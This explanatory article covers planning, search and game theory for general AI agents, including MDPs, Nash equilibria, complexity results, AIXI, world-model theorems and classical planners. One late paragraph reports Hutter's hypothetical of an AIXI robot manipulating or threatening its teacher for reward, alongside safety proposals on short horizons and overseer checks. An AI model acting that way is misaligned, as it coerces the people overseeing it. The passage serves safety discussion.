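# Planning, search and game-theoretic decision-making in artificial general intelligence

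## What planning, search and game theory each contribute

Planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences before acting. A route finder does this when it compares roads before a trip, and a chess program does it when it looks several moves ahead. Research on search concerns how to generate and compare possible courses of action without examining all of them. Game theory, which comes from mathematics and economics, deals with decisions whose outcome also depends on what other decision-makers do. Current systems combine search and game theory with machine learning, but researchers disagree about whether planning will need a separate component built by engineers or whether a large trained network will learn to plan by itself.

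The question matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, across many fields, including tasks its builders did not prepare it for. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition and notes that many candidates come from the companies that sell the models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares definitions based on economic tasks, human professions and ten domains of human cognition. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is not a fixed standard, because people vary so widely in ability, schooling and tools. Some researchers therefore prefer a scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose proposal appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), grade agents on five levels of generality, and only the top level covers every cognitive task a person can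 do.

### States, actions and plans

For example, a delivery truck might serve a depot, a shop and a house. The truck and two parcels start at the depot. The red parcel must go to the shop and the blue one to the house.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the position of the truck and of each parcel. The truck can be in three places and each parcel in four (the same three places or on the truck), so there are 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 states. An *action* changes the state by driving the truck somewhere, loading a parcel or unloading one. The *state space* is all 48 states and the actions that lead from one to another, like a map of 48 points with arrows between them. The *goal* is a condition on states, here that the red parcel is at the shop and the blue parcel is at the house. Three of the 48 states meet it, because the truck can be in any of its three places.

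A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the present state to the goal. The shortest plan here has six steps: load red, load blue, drive to the shop, unload red, drive to the house, unload blue. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, so for this truck it is a table with 48 entries. If somebody takes the blue parcel off at the shop by mistake, the six-step plan fails, but the policy still has an entry for the new situation. A policy can come from planning, imitation or trial and error, and one cannot tell which from the table alone.

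Planning also needs a *world model*, anything that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. A programmer can write the truck's model by hand. The classic notation, which goes back to the Stanford Research Institute's STRIPS planner, lists the preconditions and effects of each action. The preconditions for loading the red parcel at the depot are that the truck and the parcel are both there. The effects are that the parcel is on the truck and no longer at the depot. Nobody can write such a list for a robot hand folding a shirt or for a negotiation, so in those cases the model has to come from data.

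Researchers call the truck's problem *classical planning* because it has one agent, a known starting state, and actions that happen one at a time and always have the predicted result.

### Why trying everything fails

An agent with 10 possible actions at each step of a 20-step task has 10^20 action sequences to choose from. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all, and ten times as long if the task had one more step.

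Recording the states already visited makes a search much faster, because many sequences of actions lead to the same state. The truck never has more than four actions available, so there are up to 4^6 = 4,096 six-step sequences, but they all run through the same 48 states, and a search that never examines a state twice finishes quickly. With twenty parcels instead of two, however, there are 3 × 4^20 states, about 3.3 trillion, although the written description of the problem is only a few lines longer. Helmert (2009) explains in *Computational complexity of classical planning* that planning takes time polynomial in the size of the state space (it grows like a fixed power of that size), which is a much weaker guarantee than time polynomial in the length of the task description.

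There are three main ways to cope. One is to search selectively, using a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. For the truck, a program can count two actions (load and unload) for every parcel still waiting in the wrong place and one (unload) for every parcel on board, and ignore the driving. This estimate is crude but good enough to rank states, and algorithms such as A* use such rankings to decide where to look next. Monte Carlo tree search, common in game-playing programs, relies instead on statistics from the sequences of actions it has already tried.

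Another way is to optimise a score over the whole action sequence at once. This suits actions that are quantities, such as steering angles. Suppose the truck must reverse into a loading bay in 20 steps, with a steering angle and a speed at each step. A plan is then a list of 40 numbers. The program starts from a guess, runs it through the world model, scores the predicted final position, adjusts the numbers to improve the score, and repeats. It can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves, even though a quite different plan would do better. The sequence with the best score may also score well only because the world model's prediction is wrong.

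The remaining option is to learn a policy in advance. Training takes a long time, but the trained network then produces an action almost immediately. The quality of that action depends on how closely the new situation resembles those in training. Extra time before acting does not help unless another procedure can use it.

Strong systems tend to combine these methods. A learned policy can narrow down which actions to explore in *decision-time search*, which is search done at the moment of acting. A *value function*, a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given state, can replace the part of the search that would go too deep.

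### Adding chance

If trucks can break down, no fixed sequence of actions is guaranteed to work. The standard description of planning under chance is the *Markov decision process*. It has states and actions as before, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. For each step of delay, a reward's value is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

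The *Bellman equation* defines the value of a state under the best policy:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best action now, plus the discounted average value of the states that the action may lead to.

Suppose the truck has only two states, sound and worn. A sound truck can go carefully, which earns 8 a day and keeps it sound, or fast, which earns 10 but leaves it worn half the time. A worn truck spends a day in the workshop, earns nothing and comes out sound. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Driving carefully forever is worth 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80, so the sound state is worth 80 and the worn state is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. Driving fast for one day and then carefully forever is worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 72) = 78.4. Careful driving is therefore better, although fast driving earns more today. For an owner who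 cares much less about the future, with $\gamma$ below 0.5, fast driving is better.

A program can find these values without guessing the policy first by using value iteration, which sets both values to zero and then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. In the first round, fast driving scores higher, 10 against 8, because only one day counts. In the second, careful driving scores higher, 17 against 14.5, and over later rounds the values of the two states approach 80 and 72. Each round adds one day to the *horizon*, the number of steps the calculation covers. Each round also visits every state, which is infeasible with trillions of states. This is one reason large systems learn an approximate value function.

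Sometimes the agent cannot see the state. If the owner cannot tell by looking whether the truck is worn, they have to act on a belief, such as "30 per cent likely to be worn". The plan then has to cover all possible beliefs, and there are infinitely many of them even with only two states.

### Adding other agents

A worn gearbox does not change its behaviour because the driver expects it to fail. A competitor might. Suppose trucks from two rival firms set out at the same moment, and each driver picks the bridge or the ring road. The bridge is fast for one truck and jammed for two. A *payoff matrix* lists what each firm earns for every combination, with the first firm's payoff written first:

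| | Second truck: bridge | Second truck: ring road |
|---|---|---|
| First truck: bridge | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| First truck: ring road | 2, 4 | 2, 2 |

A *best response* is an action with the highest payoff given what the others do. The first driver's best response is the ring road if the other truck takes the bridge (a payoff of 2 instead of 1), and the bridge if the other truck takes the ring road (4 instead of 2). If the first driver thinks the other will take the bridge with probability $p$, the bridge has an average payoff of $4 - 3p$ and the ring road has a payoff of 2, so the bridge is better only when $p$ is below two thirds. The second driver makes the same calculation about the first. Each driver's choice therefore depends on what they expect the other to do, which depends in part on what the other expects them to do.

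A *Nash equilibrium* puts a stop to this regress. It is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Writing $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, $\sigma_i^*$ for that player's equilibrium strategy and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's, the condition is

$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \sigma_i.$$

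A player with a *mixed* strategy picks actions at random with set probabilities. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) gives a test for two-player games. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the other player's strategy. The road game has three equilibria. In two of them, the trucks take different roads. In the third, each driver takes the bridge with probability two thirds, and both roads have an expected payoff of exactly 2. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

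The road game is *general-sum* because the firms' combined earnings vary, from 2 to 6, so they can gain together. But the firms can't settle who gets the bridge by calculating privately. Each prefers the equilibrium in which its own truck gets it, and if both act on that preference, both earn 1. A signal that both drivers can see would help. If the signal is set by a coin flip and sends one truck to each road, each firm earns 3 on average, and neither driver gains by ignoring it. Game theorists call this arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*.

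In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, a truck carrying cash can use a bridge or a tunnel, and a robber waits at one of them. The firm loses 1 if they meet on the bridge, 3 if they meet in the tunnel, and nothing otherwise. A robber who can predict the route will always meet the truck. If the truck randomly takes the bridge three times in four, the expected loss is 0.75 wherever the robber waits. This guarantee requires no knowledge of the robber, which is why programs for two-player poker aim for an equilibrium, often through regret matching, a rule that shifts play towards actions that would have done better in the past. Equilibrium play has no such guarantee in general-sum games or games with three or more players. An agent can play its part of one equilibrium perfectly and still do badly because the others are playing a different one.

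### How hard these problems are

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution to a "yes" case in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that can be solved with polynomial memory and unlimited time. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

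Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$^1_1$*, note that Bylander's result holds even when no action has more than two preconditions.

The standard proof encodes any computation that runs in a limited amount of memory as a planning problem. The facts of the planning problem record the machine's internal state, the position of its read head and the contents of every memory cell. Each rule of the machine becomes a set of actions, one per cell, and the goal is to reach the machine's accepting state. A plan exists exactly when the computation ends in "yes", so a general planner would have to be able to determine the answer to every such computation. A plan can also be far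 longer than the description of the problem it solves. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes a few lines to state and 1,048,575 moves to solve.

This result describes the worst case over all problems that can be written in the planning language, so some families of problems can still be easy. For example, finding some plan for the twenty-parcel truck is easy because the truck can carry the parcels one at a time.

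Finding a Nash equilibrium calls for a different complexity class, because an equilibrium always exists and the difficulty lies in finding it. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1991 for searches of this type. The problem that defines the class involves a vast set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so that the points form chains and loops. Given one end of a chain, another end must exist, and following the arrows leads to it, but the chain may be exponentially long. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) traces how Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) then proved it for two players in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. The proof builds a game in which every equilibrium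 reproduces, gate by gate, the circuits that define such a chain. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the problem as about as close to NP-complete as a search with a guaranteed solution can be.

Two-player zero-sum games are easier to solve than general games because linear programming can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff matrix. Correlated equilibria are also comparatively easy to compute. In general games, finding a Nash equilibrium becomes harder if it must be the one that gives a particular player the highest payoff. That problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

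Finding an approximate equilibrium is somewhat easier than finding an exact one. In an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing strategy alone. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) describes the classic algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. With $N$ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, some approximate equilibrium always has each player using only about $(\log N)/\epsilon^2$ actions, so a program can try all the small combinations in time $N^{O((\log N)/\epsilon^2)}$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, this is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time.

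Whether faster algorithms exist now looks less settled than it used to. Many *lower bounds*, results that no algorithm can beat a certain running time, assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the problem of setting $n$ true-or-false variables so that a list of conditions, each on three variables, all hold. ETH is the hypothesis that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with a machine-checked proof. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm runs in roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, and that exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of $n$. An internal Claude model discovered a further refutation, presented in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

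The refutation of ETH undermines some results in game theory. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, showed that if ETH is true, finding an approximate equilibrium with close to the best total payoff takes more than polynomial time. Their conclusion may well be correct, but their argument no longer supports it. The lower bounds for finding any approximate equilibrium rest on two separate conjectures, "ETH for PPAD" and "PCP for PPAD", which the refutation of ETH does not automatically refute. One manuscript in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the work of an unreleased OpenAI model, is titled "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

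The two classifications do not depend on ETH. Bylander's proof and that of Chen and colleagues translate problems into one another without assuming anything about how long any of them takes to solve. An assumption is needed only to conclude that a complete problem has no fast algorithm. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) reports a general belief that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but this is unproven, and so is the claim that PSPACE is larger than P. P versus NP was also still open in November 2026, as Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

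Planning programs in practical use gain nothing from OpenAI's new algorithm either. Some of them translate their problem into logical conditions and pass it to a solver for problems like 3-SAT, so the algorithm might have helped them. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established practical method for solving such problems. The algorithm also brings no progress on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through $n$ stops, where the best algorithms still need about $2^n$ steps.

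## Why a general agent is expected to need planning

An agent that has only one job can rely on stored responses. For the delivery truck, a table with 48 entries gives a good action in every state, but only for one goal. Any non-empty set of the 48 states could be a goal, so there are about 280 trillion possible goals. There are even more goals that come in a sequence, such as delivering the red parcel and then fetching the blue one back. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calculates that if a goal can also let the agent choose among any number of such sequences, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

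No agent can practise every possible goal in advance. The usual argument for planning is that an agent with a new goal has to combine actions in a sequence it has never seen, and that it can do this if it knows what each action does. For example, a dispatcher who knows the preconditions and effects of driving, loading and unloading can work out how to fill even an unusual order.

This argument has a gap. Unlike a lookup table, a trained network may respond sensibly to an unfamiliar goal because the goal resembles others from its training, without working out any consequences. Much of the disagreement is about how far this generalisation extends.

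### AIXI

One version of the argument ignores the cost of computation altogether. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent for an unknown world. To define it, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined two older theories. Sequential decision theory, which includes the Bellman equation, gives the best actions for an agent that knows the probabilities of what will happen. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction covers prediction when nobody knows the probabilities, by averaging over all the computer programs that could have produced the data so far. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the resulting agent in one line:

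$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown program $q$ running on a universal computer $U$. The last sum covers every program that turns the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ into a given series of observations $o$ and rewards $r$, and the early part of that series must match what AIXI has already seen. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simpler explanations count for more. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$ of the agent's life. The alternating maxima and sums are the look-ahead. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum picks the best action in the resulting situation. Hutter describes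 this part as a tree search that runs to the end of the agent's life.

Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has observed so far, one two bits longer than the other. In both, a left lever always gives a reward of 5. A right lever always gives 0 in the shorter program and 10 in the longer one. The two extra bits reduce the longer program's weight to a quarter of the shorter one's, so the shorter program has probability 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. With one cycle left, the right lever has an expected reward of only 2, so AIXI pulls the left one. With ten cycles left, pulling the left lever every time gives a total of 50, while trying the right lever once and then sticking with the better lever gives an expected total of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 45 = 56. AIXI therefore tries the right lever whenever more than four cycles remain, even though its formula has no separate term that rewards exploration.

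Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although other agents do better in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly. The approximation that Hutter considered the most powerful in 2012 combined a predictor from data compression with Monte Carlo tree search. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a very small version of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues report that there is still no practical algorithm that scales.

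AIXI plans by definition, so it is not proof that a general agent must plan. Later theorists have tried removing the planning. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks one action ahead and predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching further. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that this arguably describes people too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

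Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also drop the model of the environment. For each available action, their agent AIQI predicts the total reward over a fixed number of coming steps. It takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random moves, and never simulates anything. They prove that, with suitable settings, its performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible and stays there. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include a correct prediction of its own future rewards. The guarantee holds only in the limit of endless experience, so AIQI could do badly for a very long time first.

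However, a theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps and otherwise predicts its own behaviour may never reach the best long-range policy. With an unlucky choice of initial beliefs, it can become trapped by pessimism about what it will do later. Kim and Lee show that Self-AIXI is near-optimal under their own conditions, so the need for look-ahead depends on the assumptions made, even for ideal agents. Genewein and colleagues accept that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, but they would still add explicit planning. They regard it as an open question how far models trained by reinforcement learning already make such decisions implicitly.

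### Search that scales, and LeCun's architecture

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He thought search and learning were the two methods that seemed to scale without limit. One of his examples was chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by searching on a huge scale.

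Exhaustive search scales badly, however. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. With 10 possible actions at each step, a year's growth lets exhaustive search look only one step further ahead. They point out that brute force fails on chess and nearly every other problem beyond toy examples, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. Deep Blue, for example, stopped examining a move as soon as one reply proved it worse than a move it had already examined.

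Sutton's lesson also doesn't settle whether search should be built into an agent or learned. Sutton warns against building in researchers' own ideas of how thinking works, and if learning scales as well as search does, enough training might produce the search too.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to build planning into the agent. His 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", describes an agent made of several trained modules. A perception module estimates the current state, and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores them. The actor then adjusts its sequence to lower the predicted cost. The agent carries out the first one or few actions, estimates the state again and repeats the process. The world model predicts abstract features of a scene and leaves out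 unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves in the wind. For familiar tasks, the agent can train a policy to imitate its own plans and then act without planning.

LeCun argued for world models at a conference in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He said that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. His new company, AMI, has raised a reported $1 billion to build world models, and some robots already plan in the way the 2022 paper proposed.

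The argument that a general agent needs planning is stronger for physical tasks than for symbolic ones. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results that required long chains of dependent steps, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But they also say that current models are clearly weak at robust planning.

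### How people plan

People are an example of general agents, and they plan within tight limits. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, starting with an influential experiment called the two-step task. A participant's first choice usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another. The participant then chooses from that pair, and the choice sometimes pays money. If a payment follows an unusual transition, a learner that repeats whatever came before a reward will make the same first choice again, but a learner with a model of the transitions will switch, because the other first choice leads to the paying pair more often.

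People's choices look like a mixture of planning and learning without a model. Some researchers dispute this reading because a sophisticated learner without a model can produce the same pattern, and a planner with mistaken beliefs about the task can look as if it has no model.

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe planning as slow and effortful, but able to find good actions in states a person has never encountered. Habit is fast but depends on similar past experience. People reduce the effort of planning by dropping unpromising branches and splitting a task into subtasks. In one model, which accounts for several of the experimental findings, people look some way ahead and then use habit to evaluate the position they have reached, much as a game program uses a value function.

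Researchers have also studied harder problems, such as a version of four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, which has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions. A computer model can predict which moves individual people make in this game. It explores the most promising moves first, prunes weak ones and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board. When researchers fit it to stronger players, it searches deeper. A study of 12.5 million online chess games found that players spent more time on positions where thinking ahead helped more, and that this tendency was greater in stronger players.

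Researchers still dispute how much of a chess expert's advantage comes from search. When Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud in the 1940s, stronger and weaker players did not differ in how they searched, but the stronger ones remembered positions better. In later experiments, time pressure affected experts more than novices, which suggests that search matters. These studies are good evidence that people plan, but an artificial agent can have far more training than a person gets in a lifetime, so it might need planning less.

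### The case against internal models

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent agent needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. An agent can look again whenever it needs to know something, so it has no internal copy to keep up to date. Brooks also argued that intelligent behaviour can emerge from simple loops between perception and action. His robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stacked such loops in layers. One layer kept a robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places.

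*Model-free* reinforcement learning is the modern form of this view. The agent learns a policy or a value function directly from rewards, without having to predict the next state. This avoids a real difficulty, because accurate models of complicated systems are hard to learn and errors in a model lead to worse plans. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) concede that model-free agents, including several that control robots, generalise across a wide range of tasks, and that this largely supports Brooks's view. They then examine whether such agents have really avoided learning a model.

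### What a capable policy reveals

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state, and its policy maps the history so far and a goal to an action. The simplest goals are conditions to meet now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals in the sequence. Some goals can also be met by completing either of two sequences.

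The *failure rate* $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

The theorem is that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its actions can work out the transition probabilities. For example, the truck wears out half the time when its driver goes fast. An investigator who does not know this figure gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can drive carefully today and then have the truck wear out on at most $k$ of the next ten fast drives, or drive fast today and then have the truck wear out on more than $k$ of the next ten. Today's drive only shows which alternative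 the agent has chosen and does not count towards the ten.

If $k$ is 4, the first alternative has a 37.7 per cent chance of success and the second 62.3 per cent, so a good agent drives fast. If $k$ is 5, the chances are reversed and a good agent drives carefully. The investigator raises $k$ from 0, sees the agent switch at 5, and correctly estimates the probability of wear as 5/10. A less reliable agent may switch at the wrong value of $k$, but only where the two alternatives have similar chances of success. With $\delta$ = 0.1, it can choose the worse alternative only when that alternative is at least nine tenths as likely to succeed as the better one, which never happens in this example.

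For a true probability $P$ and an estimate $\hat P$, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt uses two subgoals and the opening action uses one, so ten fast drives need a depth of 21. With $P$ = 0.5 and $\delta$ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11, which allows five attempts, and 0.07 at depth 101, which allows fifty. Even for an agent with $\delta$ = 0.9, the bound is 0.07 if that failure rate holds up to depth 901. The bound is less informative for rare events. With $P$ = 0.001 and $\delta$ = 0.1, it is 0.0047 at depth 101, nearly five times $P$, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about such events.

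Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes do not need a model of transition probabilities, because they need to know which action is most likely to bring about the outcome, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such an agent gives no information about the size of any transition probability. For instance, if all actions had identical effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were.

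They also tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then used goals of increasing depth to recover the transition probabilities. For the agents with the most training, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200. For those with the least, it stayed above 0.15 even at depth 600. All the agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the method still worked when the average failure rate was low. But each agent was built to learn a model and compute its actions from it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent known to have one. It does not test whether a model-free agent acquires one.

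Richens and colleagues assumed a deterministic agent that sees the full state. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. The proof for random agents requires $\delta$ below one half, because an agent that chose between the alternatives of every either-or goal by coin toss would reveal nothing, yet would succeed at least half as often as the best agent. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough, and that the error shrinks faster with them, roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$.

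The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until it has made enough attempts, possibly without ever knowing whether it has succeeded. The result would fail in a world where all states look the same if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe. Cifuentes adds that it might also fail if slower success counted for less.

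### From having a model to planning with it

These theorems rule out one version of Brooks's position, because they show that an agent cannot be reliable at long and varied goals if its behaviour carries no information about how its world works. But Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In the truck example, the investigator does the calculating and the agent only has to choose. A table that listed the right action for every goal would also pass the test. A reader could work out the model from the table, just as they could work out journey times from a timetable that doesn't print them.

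A table of answers for all goals would be impossibly large. An agent that handled every goal would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a model with a search procedure is an obvious candidate. In the 20-state world, the full model is a list of 2,000 probabilities. But the proofs do not require competence at all goals. Cifuentes's version needs a number of goals proportional only to $n$, so a small table of answers to those goals would contain the model and be useless for anything else. A real network could lie anywhere between these extremes, with good rules of thumb for common goals and none for the rest. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it searches when it acts, and they have found signs of planning in some networks with no built-in planner.

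Some safety researchers single out long-horizon planning as a source of risk, because an agent that looks far ahead can find steps that its designers did not foresee and whose benefits come only later. Hutter suggests that an AIXI robot might, for example, manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers train agents to optimise only over short horizons, which would make it harder for them to earn reward through unintended multi-step strategies. In partial reply, Richens and colleagues argue that the better an agent is at long-range goals, the more accurate the world model that overseers can extract from it, and that such a model could help them check the agent's plans in advance. They have shown this only in their 20-state world, and no one has yet developed methods that would work on large systems.

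## Classical planners and language models on the same planning problems

Classical planning problems allow a direct comparison between planning programs and trained language models because each problem's written description is complete. Both can start from the same text, and another program can check whether the resulting plan works. For years the planning programs did much better. The best language models now match them on some kinds of problem, but use far more computation.

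### How a classical planner works

In STRIPS, a state is the set of facts that are true in it. An action's *add effects* make facts true, and its *delete effects* make them false. Most planners today read preconditions and effects written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a problem into two files. The domain file describes the actions in general terms, such as driving a truck from one city to a connected city. The task file names the particular trucks, cities and packages and gives the starting state and the goal. The same domain file can therefore be used for any number of delivery tasks.

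Suppose a truck is in London and a package is in Paris, and the package should be in London. Four actions matter:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to Paris | truck in London | truck in Paris | truck in London |
| Load in Paris | truck in Paris, package in Paris | package in truck | package in Paris |
| Drive to London | truck in Paris | truck in London | truck in Paris |
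| Unload in London | truck in London, package in truck | package in London | package in truck |

The shortest plan uses all four, in this order.

For larger tasks the planner needs a heuristic, which it can compute from the lists alone by ignoring the delete effects. In this *relaxed* version of the problem, a fact that has become true stays true. Once the truck has driven to Paris, it is in both cities, so it can load the package in Paris and unload it in London without driving back. The relaxed plan has three steps instead of four. Any plan that solves the real problem also solves the relaxed one, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real plan. Counting only the remaining loading and unloading steps would give an estimate of 2, but a person would have to design that heuristic using knowledge of trucks.

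Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard. The widely used FF heuristic, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel introduced in 2001, instead finds a relaxed plan in polynomial time. That plan may not be the shortest, so the heuristic's estimate is sometimes too high.

Search methods differ in how they use the estimate. *Hill climbing* moves only to a next state with a lower estimate. It fails on the London truck at the first step, because the only possible action is to drive to Paris, and the estimate there is still 3 (load, drive, unload). *Greedy best-first search* keeps a list of all the states it has reached but not yet examined and always examines the one with the lowest estimate, so it can get past such flat stretches. A* also counts the cost so far. It examines the state with the lowest value of

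$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

where $g(s)$ is the cost of the cheapest known path to state $s$ and $h(s)$ is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. For the London truck, $f$ is 0 + 3 = 3 at the start, 1 + 3 = 4 in Paris, and 4 at every later step.

A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, A* finds a plan with the lowest total cost. If each action costs 1 and A* selects a goal state that it reached in four steps, every other state on its list has an $f$ of at least 4, so no plan through those states can be shorter.

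*Satisficing* planners, which accept any valid plan, mostly use greedy search. LAMA, which researchers have long used as a baseline, combines relaxation with *landmarks*, facts that every plan must make true at some point, such as the package being in the truck. Scorpion Maidu won the satisficing track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The related planner Scorpion searches for optimal plans with A*. It solves several simplified versions of a task and divides the cost of each action among them, so it can add their estimates without overestimating the cost of reaching the goal.

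A classical planner is *sound* if it returns only valid plans, *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and *optimal* if it returns a plan of the lowest possible cost. Completeness and optimality are guaranteed only if the planner has enough time and memory, which it often lacks because the general planning problem is PSPACE-complete.

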